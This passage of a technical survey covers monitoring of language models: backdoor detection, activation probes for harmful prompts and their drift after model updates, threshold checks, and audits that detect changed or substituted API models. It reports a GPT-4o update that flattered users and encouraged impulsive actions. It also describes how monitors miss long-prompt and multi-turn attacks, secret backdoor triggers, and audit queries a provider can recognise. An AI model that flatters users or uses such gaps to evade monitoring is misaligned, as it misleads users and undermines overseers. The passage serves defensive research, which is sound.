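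The results on language models are more relevant to inputs that look familiar. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply whenever the user's biography was that of a software engineer, which is not unusual in itself. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.554, the best of four activation-based methods reached 0.761, and functional attribution reached 0.982. Functional attribution seems to respond more to what the model does with the biography than to how unusual the text is.

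The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition, but this adds little because activation-based detectors had already done so on a harder version of the task. Keenan and colleagues kept the test questions as easy as the trusted ones, so they did not test whether the method can ignore a harmless increase in difficulty.

They also tested the method on ordinary OOD detection, using a slightly different measure of loss. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given new classes that resemble the classes it was trained on, the version that judges each image separately had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.880 for softmax confidence and 0.906 for the best method. The method therefore responds to unfamiliar inputs as well as to backdoors. Developers can't tell from an alarm which of these they have found, and the question of harmless novelty remains open.

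Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor with a low threshold, then using functional attribution only on the examples the monitor flags. This saves time, but functional attribution can't catch any anomalies the monitor misses.

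The trusted set can be small. In one test on images, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. Choosing the examples is difficult because developers have to trust the mechanism behind each output as well as the output itself. They can check an answer against a label, but a match doesn't show that the model reached the answer for an acceptable reason.

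## Activation probes when inputs or the model change

Developers who have labeled examples of what they want to catch can train an activation probe. An anomaly detector learns only what normal activations look like, while a probe learns what separates, say, harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe gives an input $x$ the score

$$s(x) = w^\top h(x;\theta) + b,$$

where $h(x;\theta)$ is again the vector of activations, and training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $T$. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

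A probe's reference distribution consists of activations. Deployment activations can move away from it when new kinds of prompts arrive, developers change the model's weights, or both happen. If only the weights change, the prompt distribution stays the same, so a data-relative alarm on the prompts won't detect the shift.

Some movement of the activations is harmless. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) kept the weights and prompts of three models fixed and changed only the numerical precision or the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). In a common 16-bit format, a new batch size typically moved an activation vector by about 1% of its length. Across all the changes, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed. Verdicts on generated text were less stable because rounding differences sometimes changed the words the model generated. When the words changed,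 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with less than 0.2% when the words stayed the same.

### Long and multi-turn inputs

Longer prompts can cause much larger errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The training data contained short prompts and some multi-turn conversations. The test data also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by combining a request with large amounts of ordinary code.

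The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, so a long prompt dilutes a harmful request. Suppose the 50 tokens of a request score 10 each and all other tokens score −0.3. The average is about 0.2 in a 1,000-token prompt and −0.3 in a 900,000-token prompt, so a threshold of 0 catches the request only in the shorter prompt. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

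Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe called MultiMax, which scores tokens with several sets of learned weights and adds up the highest score from each set instead of averaging across tokens. This prevents dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

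The design they selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

$$s(x) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. A single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax, and text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the score of a harmful passage.

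| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
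| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, which may explain part of the failure on long ones. The attention probe missed most of the long attacks but raised almost no false alarms on long prompts, so its threshold was probably too high for them. A larger version of MultiMax missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Error rates at a single threshold don't measure how well either probe would have done with a threshold chosen for long prompts.

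Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new design did about as well on long prompts without that expense. However, the new design did not solve multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. The best probe in the table missed about a quarter of these attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. Another probe, which used a moving average, missed only 5% but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

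Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a language model, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini. One combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google drew on the findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

A data-relative alarm would be useful here, because prompt length and the number of turns are easy to measure. It could warn developers when inputs go beyond the range on which they tested the probe.

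### Fine-tuning and quantization

Developers often change a model after training its probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well the old probes work on the updated model. Duan used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and probes for four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan trained each probe on the original model, updated the model, and ran the unchanged probe on the new activations. Duan completed 2,520 of these tests by combining the models, targets and updates with six layers and five training samples.

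Some of the updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
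|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little damage because its designers try to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The probe's target also mattered, with large drops in 57% of the cells for personal information but only 8% of those for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning had trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the features that the personal-information probes relied on. But other fine-tuning had trained refusal directly, and the refusal probes still worked well.

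AUROC can understate how much recall a probe loses at a strict threshold. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The updated models usually still contained the information that the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on these models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the difference between the two classes to another direction in activation space, to which the old probe was less sensitive.

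This suggests a repair that needs no labels. Developers run the same prompts through the old and new models, then fit a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe scores the mapped activations:

$$s(x) = w^\top A\,h(x;\theta_{\text{new}}) + b$$

If the update had only rotated the activations, $A$ would reverse the rotation. Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it succeeded on all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was a lenient one, recovering half the lost AUROC, but many repairs recovered much more. For example, the personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The method requires the old model's activations, so developers need to store some before they replace that model.

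A probe doesn't always need repair after a large change in the activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. Tsatsos then applied the probes to versions further trained for chat or reasoning. The direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC never fell by more than 0.015.

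Geometry explains part of this, because a rotation by 30° leaves $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the separation between the classes along the old direction. The probes on the reasoning models kept more than that, between 88% and 98%. A developer who measured only the rotation could therefore replace probes that still rank prompts well.

But probes that rank prompts well can still raise many false alarms. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in one collection.

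### The same ranking with many more false alarms

A deployed probe has a fixed threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the practical consequences in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes for harmful prompts on open models of up to 9 billion parameters and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later release or a later stage of its training, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 such updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

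The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version produced the largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other case had a larger change in AUROC. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become outdated.

For example, suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of benign prompts exceed it. AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount.

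The calculation can also include recall. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread as those of benign prompts and a mean 1.96 standard deviations higher, which gives the AUROC that Shire and Kim measured before the update. The calculated results are close to the measured ones.

| | Calculation, before | Calculation, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
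| False-positive rate | 1% | 15% | 1.01% | 15.12% |
| Recall | 36% | 82% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

The probe now catches twice as many harmful prompts, but it also raises far more false alarms. If 10 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, the monitor goes from about 4 correct alarms and 101 false ones to 8 correct and 1,510 false, so reviewers would have about 14 times as many alarms to review. Prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, are especially likely to cause false alarms. With a probe at another layer of the same model, the share of such prompts flagged rose from 5% to 48%.

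Scores can also move down. In the calculation, lowering every score by 1.3 standard deviations would reduce recall from 36% to 5%, again without changing AUROC. Something similar happened when Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral's chat model with version 0.2. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer alarms.

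The increase to 15% may not be typical of deployed systems. In the first half of the study, which contained eight of the ten increases, Shire and Kim gave chat models plain text without the formatting that marks a user's message. In the second half, they used the normal chat formatting, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The two halves also tested different kinds of updates, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the formatting.

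Fine-tuning a model for safety may also disrupt a probe more than general fine-tuning does. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on either general instructions or safety data. On a logarithmic scale, safety data moved the false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target as general instructions did. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful.

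### Checking and resetting the threshold

Developers can look for these failures after an update without collecting new labels. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer from the first half of their study. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

The ranking check uses Duan's criteria and raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. It needs labeled prompts, but developers can reuse those they already have.

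The estimated-rate check uses only the benign prompts that originally set the threshold. Developers score them with the old and new models and calculate the mean and standard deviation each time, $\mu_0, \sigma_0$ before and $\mu_1, \sigma_1$ after. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

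where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is −0.5, the mean rises from −4 to −3, and the standard deviation grows from 1.5 to 1.8. The estimated false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 8.2%, so $G$ is about 8 and the alarm goes off.

A more general check applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the same two sets of scores and raises an alarm if their distributions differ.

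| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Direct count of benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The ranking check missed nearly all the damage because AUROC had barely changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most damage, but it also raised an alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases. It responds to any large enough difference between the distributions, including differences in mid-range scores that don't affect which prompts exceed the threshold. The estimated rate is more useful because it measures the share of benign prompts that the monitor flags, which developers want to keep constant.

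Even a direct count can be inaccurate. With 1,000 stored prompts, only about ten exceed a 1% threshold, so chance can make the count considerably higher or lower.

The estimate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. In the second half of the study, Shire and Kim examined 22 cases where the rate had clearly changed. The mean and spread together explained the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 77% of these cases, compared with 41% for the mean alone. General measures of how much the model has changed are less helpful. The activations of Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, were almost identical by a standard measure of similarity (at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer), but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

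If the false-positive rate has changed, developers can score the stored benign prompts with the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first half of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate within 2% of its target in all nine cases. However, changing the threshold doesn't always restore recall. For the Mistral-7B update, recall with the new threshold was 35.1%, slightly below the original 39.6%.

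Probes still need their thresholds reset after Duan's realignment. Shire and Kim tried the realignment in 27 cases, nine of them with their own fine-tuned models, and the realigned probes still ranked prompts well. But the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections.

Checks on stored benign prompts also won't reveal an update that lowers only the scores of harmful prompts. The monitor will miss more of those prompts while its false-positive rate stays the same, so developers need to score some labeled harmful prompts too. If users have started sending different kinds of prompts, the stored ones may no longer represent the traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of last year's benign prompts could flag a much larger share of this year's.

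### Using distances to shared examples

A different approach is to give the probe inputs that change less when the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Let $g(x)$ be the activations from several layers joined into one long vector. For anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the probe receives the $k$ numbers

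$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)^\top g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right).$$

The list has the same length for every model, so developers can apply the probe to a model with a different number of layers or activations.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes for unsafe prompts on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. On average, ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098 of AUROC, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning, while probes that used angles across six layers lost between 0.001 and 0.042. Probes that used angles from a single layer were less reliable, and on the larger model they did worse than ordinary probes, losing up to 0.130.

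Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the angles between them, but this can explain the advantage only if developers recompute the anchors' activations with the new model. The best results came from keeping the old ones. Recomputing them made little difference in some cases and made the probes worse in others. Combining several layers may be the more important part of the method.

The probes also often worked when transferred between separately trained models. In a safety test on the BeaverTails dataset, probes trained on the monitored model had an average AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.864 for probes transferred from another model. But transfer sometimes failed. Transferred probes for predicting whether a model would solve a math problem were close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787,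 so the model's activations contained predictive information that the transferred probes failed to detect.

Transfer losses were larger at a low false-positive rate. When probes predicted a model's own judgment of whether its answers were safe, transfer lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 99.5% to 76.0%. That recall depends on a threshold that gives a 10% false-positive rate on the new model, so developers who transfer a probe still need benign examples from that model to set the threshold.

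## Alarms for changes in a model's behavior

Developers can reset a probe after an update only if they know it happened. Many build products on a model that another company runs, using an API that accepts prompts and returns the model's responses. The company can change the model without telling these developers or a regulator who certified it. Developers and regulators could both use an alarm that compares the model's current behavior with its earlier behavior.

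### Three causes of a changed output stream

Suppose a developer finds that 3% of a chatbot's responses are toxic, up from 2%. This share depends on the prompts as well as the model:

$$\text{toxic share} = \sum_g Q(g)\,r(g)$$

$Q(g)$ is the share of prompts of type $g$, and $r(g)$ is how often the model gives a toxic response to them. In this invented example, the prompts were originally 90% ordinary and 10% provocative, and the model gave toxic responses to 1% of the ordinary prompts and 11% of the provocative ones. Any of three causes could produce the same rise.

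| Cause | What changed | Toxic share, live traffic | Toxic share, original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different users | Provocative prompts rise to 20% of traffic | 3% | 2% |
| A different model | Toxic responses to provocative prompts rise to 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Same model, new inputs | A new kind of prompt replaces 10% of traffic, with toxic responses 11% of the time | 3% | 2% |

The live responses alone don't distinguish these causes. The clinical-notes alarm in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* monitored a single live stream, so any of the three could have set it off. Sending the original prompts again keeps $Q$ constant. If the responses still change, the cause must be the model or the system that runs it.

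Developers can also send each live prompt to both the old and new versions. A change in users then affects both versions equally, and the comparison covers what people are asking now. But the old version must still be running, and people outside the company that hosts it often can't access it.

### Betting that the behavior has changed

The audit by Richter and colleagues uses such pairs. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the behavior scores of the baseline and current models' responses to a prompt. The distance between the two distributions of scores is

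$$D = \max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a small neural network whose output stays between $-q$ and $q$, for some $q$ below ½. The null hypothesis is that $D$ is no larger than the tolerance $\epsilon$. The audit bets against this hypothesis as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of $W_0 = 1$.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score the responses.
3. Update the wealth, using a network trained only on earlier scores:
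$$W_t = W_{t-1} \cdot \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$
4. Raise an alarm if $W_t \geq 1/\alpha$.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and return to step 2.

If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator is at most $1+\epsilon$ on average, which is never more than $e^\epsilon$, so the wealth is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the audit runs.

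Suppose that only the current model gives a toxic response on 10% of prompts, and only the baseline does on 2%. Suppose also that the network has learned to output 0.25 for a harmless response and −0.25 for a toxic one, the most extreme values allowed. With zero tolerance, the wealth grows by half on 10% of prompts, falls by half on 2% and stays the same on the rest. It typically reaches 20 after about 110 prompts. A tolerance of 0.02 reduces the wealth by about 2% at every prompt, so the alarm takes about 450 prompts to go off. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never go off, even though the true distance is 0.04.

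Richter and colleagues prove that the audit eventually detects a shift larger than the tolerance if the network learns to make profitable enough bets. The example shows that this condition can fail when the shift is only slightly larger than the tolerance. Developers should therefore set the tolerance somewhat below the smallest change that would worry them.

### Toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first set the audit's tolerance to zero and tested it on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training, saved ten versions along the way, and scored responses with an automatic toxicity classifier. With up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When the researchers compared a model with itself, using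 different random seeds, fewer than 5% of audits raised an alarm.

For the next test, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as classifying text and translating. To choose a tolerance, they changed only the original model's sampling settings and found that its toxicity scores moved by a distance of 0.0038. At tolerances this low, the audit flagged all five fine-tuned models in all 24 repetitions with 4,000 prompts. It flagged a model less often as the tolerance rose toward that model's true distance from the original.

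The highest tolerance tested was 0.076, the distance to a version of Llama 3 that someone had trained to refuse fewer requests. Surprisingly, one of the five, fine-tuned on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than that version. A developer who audited only the updates that seemed relevant to toxicity would have missed it.

The second case study measured translation from English into Spanish and French. The tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3's scores with a simple prompt and with one that included worked examples. The examples raised the average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0.168 to 0.177. The researchers compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. After 100 prompts, the audit had detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs.

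Running a few hundred prompts is much less work than running a full set of safety evaluations, so developers could run this audit after every update and the full evaluations only when it raises an alarm. However, Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good scoring function for deception or for deliberate underperformance on tests.

### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

A customer may not have a particular behavior in mind and may just want to know whether the model is the one advertised. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the full text of responses from an endpoint, meaning one provider's service for one model, with responses from a reference copy. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two responses to the same prompt match. If $y_1, y_2$ come from the reference and $y'_1, y'_2$ from the endpoint, the distance is

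$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_1,y_2)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y'_1,y'_2)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1,y'_1)].$$

Suppose each response is a single word, and the reference model says "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the endpoint says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two responses from the reference model match 82% of the time, two from the endpoint match 52% of the time, and one from each match 58% of the time. The distance is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two models were identical.

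In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized models and models with watermarked text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model would have. The distance was only moderately related to quality, explaining 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints on a set of coding problems.

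Regular monitoring needs a cheaper test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token and compare the average log probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens. In tests on small open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. In more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, the method found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers replied to questions but declined to give details. The method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to LLM APIs, reported.

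Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. At temperature $T$, a lead of $\Delta$ in the logits gives the first of two tokens a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update makes one token's logit 0.01 higher than the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a handful of samples can detect. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using at most five prompts with such ties per endpoint, and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in a provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a completely different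 model.

### Tolerating honest differences

Tests this sensitive also respond to changes in how the same model is run. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, regularly send 800 short requests to each endpoint and accumulate evidence that the responses have changed. In controlled tests, they detected a new model, a quantized model and new serving software at the next check. A change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In live monitoring, one provider confirmed that an alarm was caused by a switch of hardware after a machine failed. Another provider's endpoint set off the alarm at nearly every check, so it had no stable behavior to compare with.

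One solution is to list the acceptable versions. Gao and colleagues raised an alarm only if an endpoint differed from both Meta's full-precision weights and the same weights at 16 bits. *API-TAIL* (2026) goes further and requires an audit to flag each honest provider in its evaluation no more than 10% of the time. Unlike the tolerance $\epsilon$, a list lets the auditor accept a large difference they know is harmless while still rejecting a smaller one that nobody approved.

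*API-TAIL* also considers providers that substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. If the substitute answers a share $\rho$ of requests, the distance used by Gao and colleagues is multiplied by $\rho^2$, so substitution on 10% of requests produces 1% of the distance that full substitution would. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports a clear separation between honest service and substitution for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, using 250 requests per audit, but that test covered only full substitution.

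### What the developers noticed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

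A test of whether the model was still the same would have raised an alarm, but OpenAI already knew it had changed the model. It needed a score for sycophancy to compare the two versions before release. User approval was a misleading substitute because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward probably made the model more agreeable, so favorable reactions were no longer independent evidence that the model had improved.

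Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025) describes two accidental changes in its models' behavior. One bug degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems at first looked like normal variation. At the peak, they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

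The 16% figure may help explain why such a fault is hard to detect. If the bugs acted like a substitute model on 16% of requests, the distance used by Gao and colleagues would be under 3% of what it would be if every request were affected. An auditor would then need roughly 40 times as many responses to detect the fault.

A later case involved the software around the model. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

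- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster.
- A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
- A new instruction told the model to keep its text short, which made its code worse.

Anthropic's evaluations and internal use did not reproduce the problems at first, and the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. In all three cases, people noticed something before automated measures detected it, although complaints are slow and noisy evidence.

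### What fixed prompts miss

The API worked normally during the Claude Code episode, so a monitor that sent fixed prompts to the API would have had nothing to detect. A monitor that used Claude Code would also have missed the deleted reasoning unless it left its test sessions idle for an hour. To isolate a change in a product, developers have to run fixed prompts through the whole product, in the ways people use it.

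The audit can also miss a change that affects only prompts outside its set. If an update affects one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of the affected ones. Repeating the audit with the same set doesn't help, but drawing new prompts each time gives another chance of including an affected one. A backdoor that only responds to a secret phrase would probably go undetected either way, and Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for such isolated changes.

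Ordinary fine-tuning is easier to detect because it tends to affect responses to all kinds of prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming data and detected the change on prompts that asked it to continue Wikipedia articles. A few fixed prompts are therefore a reasonable alarm for accidental or routine changes to a model's weights, but unchanged responses to them don't show that the responses that matter most have stayed the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audits unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing an equality test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

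If an auditor sends the letter "x" every hour, a dishonest provider could also recognize these requests and use the advertised model for them and a cheaper one for the rest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a test designed to avoid query patterns that a provider could detect. The auditor needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which is available for open models but not for most commercial ones.

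### Why sameness is not safety

The translation audit raised its alarm because Aya was much better than Llama 3. The network can bet on a rise or a fall in the scores, so the alarm does not indicate whether the behavior has improved. A developer who only wants to detect deterioration has to check the direction of the change afterward or use one of the alarms on the model's risk.

The choice of reference also matters, because small changes can add up if developers compare each update only with the one before. Ten updates that each shift the toxicity scores by 0.0038 would all pass an audit that tolerates shifts of that size, but together they could shift the scores by 0.038, half the distance to the version of Llama 3 trained to refuse less. Leshin and colleagues adopt a new baseline after each detected change, which is convenient for logging changes, but a regulator would have to keep comparing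 the model with the version it certified.

Comparing a model with an earlier version cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. If OpenAI had used the sycophantic April 25 version of GPT-4o as the baseline for its audits, the alarm would have stayed silent while that version was in use and gone off when OpenAI returned to the better one.

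## When a model's own outputs decide where it is trusted

A model's confidence can reflect the same faults as its answers, just as an earlier version of the model can share those faults. Many systems still use confidence to decide which answers to accept. This is safe only if the model makes few errors when it is confident. If nobody tests that assumption, the monitoring is circular, because it relies on the model's own outputs to decide when to trust the model.

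### Trusting a model because it is confident

Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer to $x$. A threshold $t$ defines the region

$$C_t = \{x : c(x) \geq t\}.$$

A developer who treats $C_t$ as the competence region, the set of inputs on which to trust the model, relies on a claim about its errors in deployment:

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q[f(x) \neq y \mid x \in C_t] \leq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. The claim may well be true, but the correct answer $y$ does not appear in the definition of $C_t$, so the definition can't make it true. If "competent" simply means "confident", every model is competent wherever it is confident, including a model that is always wrong.

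Consider a classifier that takes a single number $x$ and answers "positive" or "negative". Its training inputs lie between −2 and 2, and its confidence is

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3|x|}}.$$

The confidence is 50% at $x = 0$ and 95.3% at $x = 1$, so a 95% threshold accepts every $x$ with $|x|$ of at least 1. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over their range and the confidence is perfectly calibrated there. The classifier then errs on 11.5% of all inputs but on only 1.5% of those that pass the threshold, so the threshold seems to work well.

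The threshold also accepts $x = 10$ and $x = 1{,}000$, where the confidence is almost exactly 100%. The training data contain no evidence about such inputs. If $x$ is a sensor reading, 1,000 may mean that the sensor has broken and the classifier's answer is no better than chance. The classifier could also be right at 1,000, and its confidence would be the same either way.

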